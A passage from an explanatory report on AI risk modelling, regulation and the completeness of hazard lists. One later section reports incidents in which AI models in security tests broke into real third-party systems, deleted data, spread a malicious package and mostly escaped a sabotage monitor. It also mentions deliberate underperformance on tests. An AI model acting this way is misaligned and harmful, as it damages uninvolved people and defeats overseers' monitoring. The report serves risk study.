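To find other systemic risks, the provider lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and information from the EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and keeps the risks that count as systemic.

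To help with this search, an appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (such as colluding with other AI systems) and 13 other sources of risk, such as the number of users. In a talk on *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder called these lists "pretty state-of-the-art". One listed capability is handling several kinds of input and output, including audio. In the invented email fraud example, that entry might have prompted the analysts to think of the director's voice.

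The provider might still drop the fraud from its list because it fits none of the four fixed risks well. An amateur who tricks a small company into paying a false invoice is not carrying out a sophisticated cyber attack or manipulating a large population. Yet SaferAI's simulated experts expected AI to increase this crime more than any of the other eight they considered. To include it, the provider would have to conclude that many such frauds together could significantly affect the European market.

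The Code requires open-ended testing, but at a later stage than Campos and colleagues propose. They use it to find risks missing from the list. Under Measure 3.2, providers do it while analysing a risk they have already identified, to understand that risk better and look for "unexpected behaviours". A team testing a model's hacking skills might well discover something unrelated, and the provider should then consider it when next compiling its list. But a provider that tests its model only in connection with the four fixed risks is less likely to make such a discovery.

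### What is in force

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their obligations. The requests show that enforcement has begun, but they do not yet show what kind of risk model the AI Office will accept.

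Outsiders may never see the best of these risk models. Signatories give the AI Office their complete frameworks and a report on each AI model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may also struggle to compare the frameworks and reports it receives. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risks.

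California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as one violation. The law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ransomware attacks that SaferAI's human panel studied cost about $800,000 each, so they fall far below the damage threshold, which applies to each incident separately.

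Jackson and colleagues note that both the European and Californian rules largely leave risk assessment methods undefined. The Californian fines could make frameworks vaguer, because a regulator can check a company's promise to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1% much more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate".

### Who decides what is "state of the art"?

Whether developers and regulators have adopted these methods matters most for Measure 3.3 of the Code, which requires a company to use state-of-the-art risk modelling unless it can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. In the Code, "best practice" means whatever providers accept as the best way to do something, while the state of the art goes beyond that to the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".

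Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, conclude that companies can't settle the question among themselves. They want a wider group of experts, including academics and civil society, to establish the standard through scientific debate. They propose three criteria for judging a method:

- *Availability*: companies can actually use it.
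- *Proportionality*: its benefits justify the burden.
- *Verifiability*: independent experts can examine it.

SaferAI's method arguably meets the first criterion because SaferAI has published the procedure, although few people are qualified to sit on the panels. It is harder to judge whether the method meets the second, because panels are slow and nobody knows whether their estimates are more accurate than a simpler method's. However, The Future Society (2026), a think tank that helped write the memo, argues in a summary with the same title that uncertain or elevated risks can justify more demanding measures.

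On the third criterion, The Future Society asks for transparent documentation and, where a method involves empirical testing, reproducible results. An expert panel can document its questions, answers and reasons well even if no one can check whether the answers are right. Expert panels could therefore become the legal standard before there is good evidence that they predict anything. That may be acceptable if the alternatives have no better evidence, but the AI Office would need to revise the standard as evidence arrived.

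Eder and colleagues would have the AI Office make the final assessment, with help from a panel of scientists. The Future Society also recommends a public register of state-of-the-art methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. This would be a lot of work for the office, which the leaders of the drafting considered understaffed in 2025. They called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Papadatos and Galizzi of SaferAI co-wrote the memo with Chin, Wisakanto and others, and these four are not neutral about the outcome because they have all helped develop or promote methods that the AI Office might have to judge.

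### How the companies score

In SaferAI's grading of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues divided risk identification into known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling. The search for unknown risks counts for 20% of the identification score. Red teaming by the company's own staff accounts for 70% of that part, and red teaming by outsiders for 30%. Identification is one of four equally weighted areas, so the search for unknown risks makes up only 5% of a company's overall score.

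The companies' failure to search for unknown risks explains only part of their low scores on identification, because full marks for unknown risks would have raised the median from 16% to 36% at most. Cohere, Microsoft and Naver scored lowest, at 7%, compared with 32% for OpenAI.

Meta scored 23% for identification and Google DeepMind 22%, but for different reasons. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas that the graders suggested: cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Meta covered fewer areas but explained better how the harm could happen. It starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected company without human help, and describes a threat scenario and the capabilities that would make it possible. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies.

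A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47% on risk identification. No company scored above 10% on finding unknown risks or on using red-team findings to revise its risk models, so such a company would have no good example to follow for either.

SaferAI both proposes the method and grades companies by it, so other assessments are a useful check. Some are more favourable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* looked for precedents for the safety measures in a draft of the Code. For most measures, it found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies, though these passages may describe much weaker practices than the measures require. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), independent reviewers found that companies still lacked transparent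 threat modelling and measurable thresholds, which agrees with SaferAI's findings.

Newer ratings suggest some progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic ranked first among nine companies, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

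These grades cover far more than risk identification, so they can't be compared directly with SaferAI's. For example, xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling in SaferAI's study because its framework described concrete routes to harm. But Stelling and colleagues report that the company released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, and removed specific capability thresholds from the final version of its framework.

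### Threat models in the industry

Companies usually call their version of risk modelling "threat modelling". The fullest industry account is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote after discussions among its member companies. It reports that several firms have made threat modelling part of their risk management, and its advice resembles SaferAI's approach. It recommends that companies divide an attack into stages, often with the help of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and state their assumptions about the attackers' skills and resources. They should then write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the methods and the estimated impact.

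SaferAI and the Frontier Model Forum differ mainly in where they begin and what they ask of experts. SaferAI's analysts favoured attacks that are already common. The Frontier Model Forum says threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and suggests that companies identify these by studying past disasters, surveying experts and holding workshops. The Forum uses experts mainly to come up with scenarios, whereas SaferAI's panels give numerical estimates for existing ones.

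Companies can then look for *bottlenecks*, the steps that hold attackers back most, and concentrate their safeguards there. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, which SaferAI later used as its list of vectors. They then considered which stages of each attack take the most resources and where AI could reduce those resources most, and wrote 50 test tasks covering different stages.

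Suppose a criminal group spends $10,000 in time and tools on an attack, including $8,000 on a single stage. An AI model that halves the cost of that stage saves the group $4,000, while one that halves the cost of everything else saves only $1,000. A company can use this analysis to decide which abilities to test and restrict without estimating any probabilities. It can't tell from the savings alone how many more attacks there will be or how much damage they will do, so the analysis replaces only part of SaferAI's method.

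Anthropic has applied pathway analysis to a different danger, that its models might sabotage its own work or its customers' work. In a pilot report published in 2025, its staff described several ways this could happen and argued that each was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. They rated the overall risk qualitatively, as very low but not negligible. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published shortly before enforcement began, reports that OpenAI has also explained how its practices fit the European Code.

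Most companies still define their thresholds by capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes a growing consensus on thresholds for models that can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and for models that can carry out whole attacks without human help. It acknowledges that companies' frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, who could do the most harm. Three of SaferAI's nine scenarios involve such attackers.

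It also leaves open how to treat a model that gives a little help to many people. If a model enables 1,000 amateurs to cause $50,000 of damage each, the total is the same as if it enabled one group to cause $50 million. A threshold for how much a model helps any one attacker could miss the first case. SaferAI's formula treats the two cases alike because it multiplies the number of attackers by the damage each causes.

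### Why companies don't publish probabilities

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds, which are based on likelihood and severity, measure risk more directly than capability thresholds. But it argues that future risks are so complex and uncertain that companies can't apply risk thresholds reliably, whereas companies can at least test what a model does. Microsoft argues for qualitative thresholds on similar grounds.

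Critics can reply that capability thresholds leave the same uncertainty in place and make it harder to see. Many companies set their threshold at "significant" or "meaningful" help to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what this means, and that the results may be hard to compare between companies. Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the company must estimate both, at least roughly.

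Campos and colleagues' paired thresholds also partly answer the practical objection, since a company would state its risk tolerance once and then work with things it can measure. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. Several companies instead judge their risks partly by comparison with competitors. If each accepts slightly more risk because the others have, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

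SaferAI's results, however, give the companies some support. Its experts disagreed so widely that a single published figure for the expected damage would invite more trust than it deserves. But that is a reason to publish a wide range, along with the experts' reasons and disagreements, rather than nothing. Even Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood bands would show whether a company thinks the chance of a disaster is 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000. Companies could publish this information while withholding details of the pathway that might help an attacker.

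## Do these methods find new hazards or only estimate known ones?

SaferAI's risk models mostly estimate harms that people had already named. A published probability covers only the harms that somebody listed, however wide its range. Building the models has also exposed missing steps in the pathways to those harms and missing tests for them, but there is much less evidence that any part of the process finds harms nobody had thought of.

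### Four kinds of novelty

People call very different findings "new". In the invented email fraud example, a *new estimate* would be that the filter misses one email in four instead of one in five. A *new factor* changes how a known scenario works, as when criminals use the director's faked voice to talk an employee out of the phone check. A *new scenario* has a different actor, target or means within the same area of risk. For example, criminals might pose as the company and defraud its customers. A *new domain* is a type of harm that nobody was assessing. If the analysts had looked only at crime, illness caused by employees trusting the model's medical advice would be a new domain.

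A new risk factor is easy to confuse with a new domain of risk. In SaferAI's example, a model becomes more dangerous once it can read long documents. That ability is a new factor in a known domain, because biological weapons were already on the list. A company could regularly discover factors like this without ever noticing a new domain.

Each part of the process can produce some kinds of novelty and not others:

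| Part of the process | Most novel result it can produce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | A domain new to the company, though not to researchers | Long published catalogues of risks |
| Crossing lists of actors, targets and vectors | A new scenario | 560 combinations, from which analysts kept mostly familiar crimes |
| Building a pathway | A new factor | Gaps in the available tests; new causes of failure in Mylius's analysis |
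| Expert panel | A new factor, if someone records the remarks | Several factors raised in SaferAI's discussions |
| Open-ended red teaming | A new domain | SaferAI's two examples, both chosen with hindsight |

Crossing lists can only recombine what is already on them. All five levels of SaferAI's actor scale describe operations by people, from hobbyists to state agencies, so none of the 560 combinations has an AI system acting without a human attacker.

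The case for building pathways is stronger. Murray and colleagues argue that the work is useful even before anyone estimates a number. Analysts may find, for instance, that one capability enables a whole group of pathways, or that a step has no good test. In the cyber study, Barrett et al. had no benchmark for the deception that phishing depends on. A company that only tracked benchmark scores would have had no reason to notice that gap.

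Besides giving estimates, the panels have raised useful new factors. The ransomware experts brought up the deposit that operators may demand from newcomers, and participants in the earlier Cybench pilot asked about details that SaferAI specified in its later scenarios. But the ransomware experts could use the deposit only to adjust their answers to questions the analysts had already written. An expert who thought the deposit was the main barrier could lower the estimate for the number of groups, but could not add a step for it.

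### Where an unfamiliar hazard drops out

Murray and colleagues report that experts suggested AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with "AI worms" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another). None of the nine scenarios resembles this.

A literature review might include an unprecedented hazard as speculation, but the analysts would find no cases of it. AI incident databases are little help because they can't contain events that haven't happened. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many of these databases also depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain incidents that attracted public attention, not the most likely or most severe ones. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem.

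The next obstacle is the choice of categories. Transport is on the list of targets, and a worm could count as malware, but the AI agent doesn't fit any level of the actor scale. Even if the analysts made an exception, they would probably prune the suggestion later, because they favour attacks that have been common in the past.

Barrett et al. also keep only scenarios in which they expect AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage. This saves work, but the analysts then judge the effect of AI before the panel does. If they wrongly expect little effect, the scenario never reaches the experts who could correct them.

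The expert panel joins too late to help find new hazards. The scenario, the steps and the benchmark tasks are already fixed, and the experts have 50 estimates to make in each round. The calculation also assigns zero probability to anything missing from the model, because the leak terms are set to zero.

These decisions all make novel hazards more likely to be left out, though each is defensible, since nobody can model 560 attacks in detail and experts give better answers to precise questions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their "selection process had a bias toward more historically common scenarios". They think the bias may be justified over the next 12 months because "the novel scenarios likely represent a fairly small part of the risk universe".

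That is plausible for ordinary crime. Most of next year's ransomware losses will probably come from attacks much like this year's. But Murray and colleagues do not estimate how small the share of new kinds of attack is, and a small share of attacks could cause a large share of the damage. They themselves advise analysts to model rare, extreme events separately.

The 12-month limit also fits poorly with the purpose of the risk models. Murray and colleagues map benchmark scores to risk so that the results will remain useful as AI improves, and the panel estimated the effect of models that could solve every task in the benchmark. A more capable model might make a new kind of attack possible, so an analyst who uses the mapping for a much stronger model two years later can no longer rely on a defence that covered only 12 months.

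Murray and colleagues also describe their approach as designed to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model. They suggest that developers could use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, perhaps to support a statement such as "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". Nine scenarios chosen in this way are much better evidence that hazards have been estimated than that all the key ones have been identified.

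### What an omitted pathway costs

Suppose analysts model every route they can think of by which criminals could cause a certain disaster, and conclude that the chance of it happening this year is 0.10. There is another route, independent of the others, with a chance of 0.15, but nobody has thought of it. The true probability is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.235

The analysts' estimate is less than half the true risk, even though they estimated every hazard on their list correctly. If the company accepts a risk of up to 0.15, it will release the model when it should not.

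More work on the known routes would hardly improve the estimate. If the analysts were unsure whether these routes add up to 0.09 or 0.11, the true total would be about 0.227 in the first case and 0.244 in the second, a difference of only 0.017. Finding the missing route would raise their estimate by 0.135.

The omission also makes safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose the company pays for a defence that halves the risk from the known routes, from 0.10 to 0.05. The total risk falls from 0.235 to about 0.193, a reduction of 18% rather than the 50% the company will believe it has achieved. The reduction is perhaps smaller still if criminals who find the known routes blocked look for another.

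Because of omissions like this, the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, which are useful for comparing defences but not for setting a limit on risk. Jackson and colleagues add that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough, and that coverage is only partial even in cyber security, which has better catalogues of attacks than most fields.

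The result may not even be a lower bound, because the estimates for the included scenarios could be too high. Suppose the modelled attacks will cause $100 million in damage and the omitted ones $150 million. A panel that assumes companies won't improve their defences might estimate $300 million for the modelled attacks alone, which is more than the true total of $250 million. Overestimating some scenarios and omitting others have opposite effects on the result, and nobody knows which effect is larger. It is safer to describe the result as an estimate for the listed scenarios only.

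The missing share also matters if regulators use a few scenarios to represent a whole category, because the limit they set then depends on a guess about the scenarios that nobody modelled. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how each scenario relates to the category and scaling the limit to match. For example, if society will accept $1 billion a year in damage from AI-enabled extortion, and the modelled scenario accounts for a tenth of that damage, the limit for the scenario is $100 million a year. But if the scenario accounts for only a twentieth, a company that stays just within the limit could be contributing to $2 billion a year in damage.

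### What a panel does with a fixed list

Experts on the largest recent AI risk panel could assess a list of risks extensively but could do little to change the list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. The risks came from the taxonomy of the AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks.

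For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad for society. Between rounds, they saw the group's answers and other experts' reasons, and could revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%.

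*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* produced many new estimates but was not designed to identify new risks. Over three rounds, participants revised their ratings of the same 24 risks. This is reasonable for a study that sets priorities, because people can't compare ratings across rounds if the list keeps changing. The paper acknowledges that its choice of categories and scales "may omit or obscure certain outcomes".

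A broad risk category can obscure a new scenario. One of the 24 risks covers cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm, from a state's autonomous weapons to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. The average expert gave it a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome. An expert worried about AI worms could have given a higher rating because of them, but a reader who saw only the percentage could not tell whether the expert was thinking of worms, nerve gas or something else. Splitting the category would have made the answers more informative, but the survey was already so long that finer categories would have overburdened the experts.

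Experts' ratings can fail to capture a listed risk if the severity scale doesn't suit it. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, if they can be harmed. The scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the risk matters. The study left this risk out of its main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

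The experts' written comments revealed more here than their ratings. For instance, the comments showed that the category "infrastructure provider" combined companies that supply computing power with companies that supply data, although the two have different responsibilities. The ratings still covered the combined group. SaferAI's ransomware panel had the same difficulty with the newcomer's deposit. In both studies, experts noticed things that the questionnaire did not cover.

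### Would the nine scenarios have included the 2026 incidents?

The scenarios in Barrett et al. can now be checked against real incidents. By September 2026, nine months after the scenarios were published, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs and described the fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

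All four began with the same type of exercise. The model received a fictional story and had to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. As is usual in such tests, it ran without the safeguards that limit cyber attacks. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up, it did. Anthropic reports what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
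- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, and stopped once it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

None of the nine scenarios covers these incidents. Each scenario starts with a person or group who wants money, secrets or disruption and picks a victim. In the incidents, people wanted to measure a model's abilities, and nobody chose the real victims. The scenarios in which criminals steal data share some middle steps with the incidents, such as getting into a system and using stolen login details. To model the incidents, an analyst would have to replace the number of criminal groups with the number of tests, then estimate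 how often a test is connected to the internet by mistake and how often the model attacks something outside the exercise. The harm differs too, since nobody demanded a ransom.

The cyber study set out to model misuse, so it leaves out damage that AI systems cause when no one intends an attack. This is fair given its aim, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the results, even if the estimates for all nine scenarios were perfect. The baseline for unintended damage of this kind is zero because it would not happen without the AI model, so all of the risk is uplift.

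Estimation was easy once somebody had named the scenario, but it could begin only after the incidents had happened. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had selected these runs because it believed the model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so the rate among runs that were actually connected is probably higher. Anthropic then simulated the situation with a task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A panel would welcome such data for most steps of a ransomware attack.

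The incidents also show why the type of novelty matters, since they involved a known hazard in a new scenario. Anthropic does not consider them a new kind of misalignment. It had already seen milder cases of models explaining away inconvenient evidence and acting recklessly to complete a task. In one business simulation, for example, a model called price-fixing unethical and then justified taking part in it. Anthropic says its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, because it had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. A list of hazards could have included "recklessness" without leading anyone to check the network connection.

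Some of the broader methods might have done better. An assessor who considered "situational awareness" together with "access control" in Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy might have asked what happens if a model misjudges whether its surroundings are real while the barrier around it is open. An analyst using STPA would ask how the testers know that the barrier is closed, much as Mylius asked how a company knows that an agent's memory has been cleared. But the right heading is easy to find after an accident, and an assessor who considered both aspects in early 2025 could have written down something else.

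A scenario can also be too narrow to cover the next case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A risk model built around accidental connections would have left out this incident too, although the behaviour was similar.

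These events fall within the 12 months for which Murray and colleagues defended their choice of familiar scenarios. They don't refute that defence, which was about how much of the total risk those scenarios account for. One ordinary type of ransomware attack causes an estimated $102 million in damage a year without any AI, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests losses on that scale. But the experts who proposed an AI agent as a new kind of actor were describing something much closer to happening than the selection rules allowed for.

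### How complete are such analyses in other industries?

Nobody in any industry can calculate exactly what proportion of hazards an analysis has missed, because that would require a complete list of hazards, but older industries have long experience of the problem. In 1978, a group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the American nuclear regulator concluded that fault trees and event trees can never be complete in a strict sense. Analysts can still try to show that whatever they have left out is small.

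The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant the following year gave the method some support. The study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Systematic analysis can therefore direct attention to the right area even if it doesn't predict the exact sequence of events. Reactors are a favourable case, however, because their possible failures are much easier to identify in advance than those of a general-purpose AI model.

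Comparing two analyses of the same system gives a more direct measure. In a 2014 study that Ziosi and colleagues cite, Potts and colleagues compared two workshops that analyzed a clinic for patients who take blood-thinning drugs. One used a form of failure mode and effects analysis adapted for health care and identified 72 risks. The other used the structured what-if technique, a guided brainstorming method, and identified 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the problems that staff interviews and investigations of past incidents had already revealed.

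Results from one clinic can't establish what share of hazards these methods miss in reactors, chemical plants or AI models. The two methods may also have described the same problem at different levels of detail, which would make the overlap look smaller than it was. Still, a clinic is far simpler than a frontier model and everyone who might use it. If the results of two structured methods overlap so little there, one team's list of AI risks is unlikely to be close to complete.

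### What would help?

The easiest change would be to add a leak term for omitted pathways instead of counting them as zero. In the example above, a leak term of 0.05 would raise the analysts' estimate from 0.10 to 0.145, and a leak term of 0.10 would raise it to 0.19. Both figures are still too low, but they are closer to the true 0.235, and the leak term makes the assumption visible so that others can dispute it. A panel could estimate the term by also predicting how many of next year's successful attacks of this type will use a route that isn't in the risk model.

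Anthropic's incidents belong to no scenario on the list, so a leak term within a scenario would not have covered them. Analysts would need a separate allowance for missing scenarios. A leak term also would not cover an error that affects every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that underestimate what an AI model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. The estimates from all the risk models would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that in a larger network of risk models, the chance of this error would outweigh every other quantity.

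Past lists could help set the size of these allowances. Each year, analysts could check how many of the serious incidents that have come to light fit a scenario they had already written down. If 16 out of 20 fit, the list covered 80% of the known incidents. They should also calculate the share of the damage it covered, because the four that didn't fit might account for most of it. The results would probably be too favourable, since familiar crimes are easier to recognise and report. But they would give a first answer to the question of how to measure coverage, which Jackson and colleagues list among the field's research priorities.

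Such a check depends on people looking for incidents and being willing to report them. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching its records, but the first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tested whether a monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour would have flagged Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of them, because the model's written reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. For incidents that companies would rather keep quiet, workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before a fix exists, and a trusted third party to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation.

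Panels could also start by having experts propose scenarios before they see the analysts' list, because people tend to anchor on examples. Each expert would write down a few ways in which the AI model could cause serious harm, including at least one without a malicious user. The group would then see all the proposals without names, add to them and vote on which to model. This might take an afternoon, compared with up to a month for the estimates. Every later round would also need a space for experts to record a missing step or a bad category, and someone responsible for acting on it. SaferAI's experts evidently had such ideas, since the AI worm appears in the published paper, although it is listed as a limitation of the method rather than a tenth scenario.

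The most informative change would be to have two teams list scenarios separately and then compare the lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one team lists 20 serious scenarios, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all serious scenarios, which suggests a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still missing. If only five scenarios appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 60, and half of them would be missing.

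The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, but neither is likely to be true. Teams that have read the same papers will name the same well-known attacks, and this extra overlap makes the estimated total too small. Two panels of simulated experts running on the same language model would be an extreme case. The teams should therefore differ in training and employer, and at least one should have no stake in the product. One might begin with past crimes and the other with the features of the AI system, as SaferAI and Wisakanto and colleagues already do. They could test the approach on a single AI model before its release, and keep both lists sealed until each team had finished.
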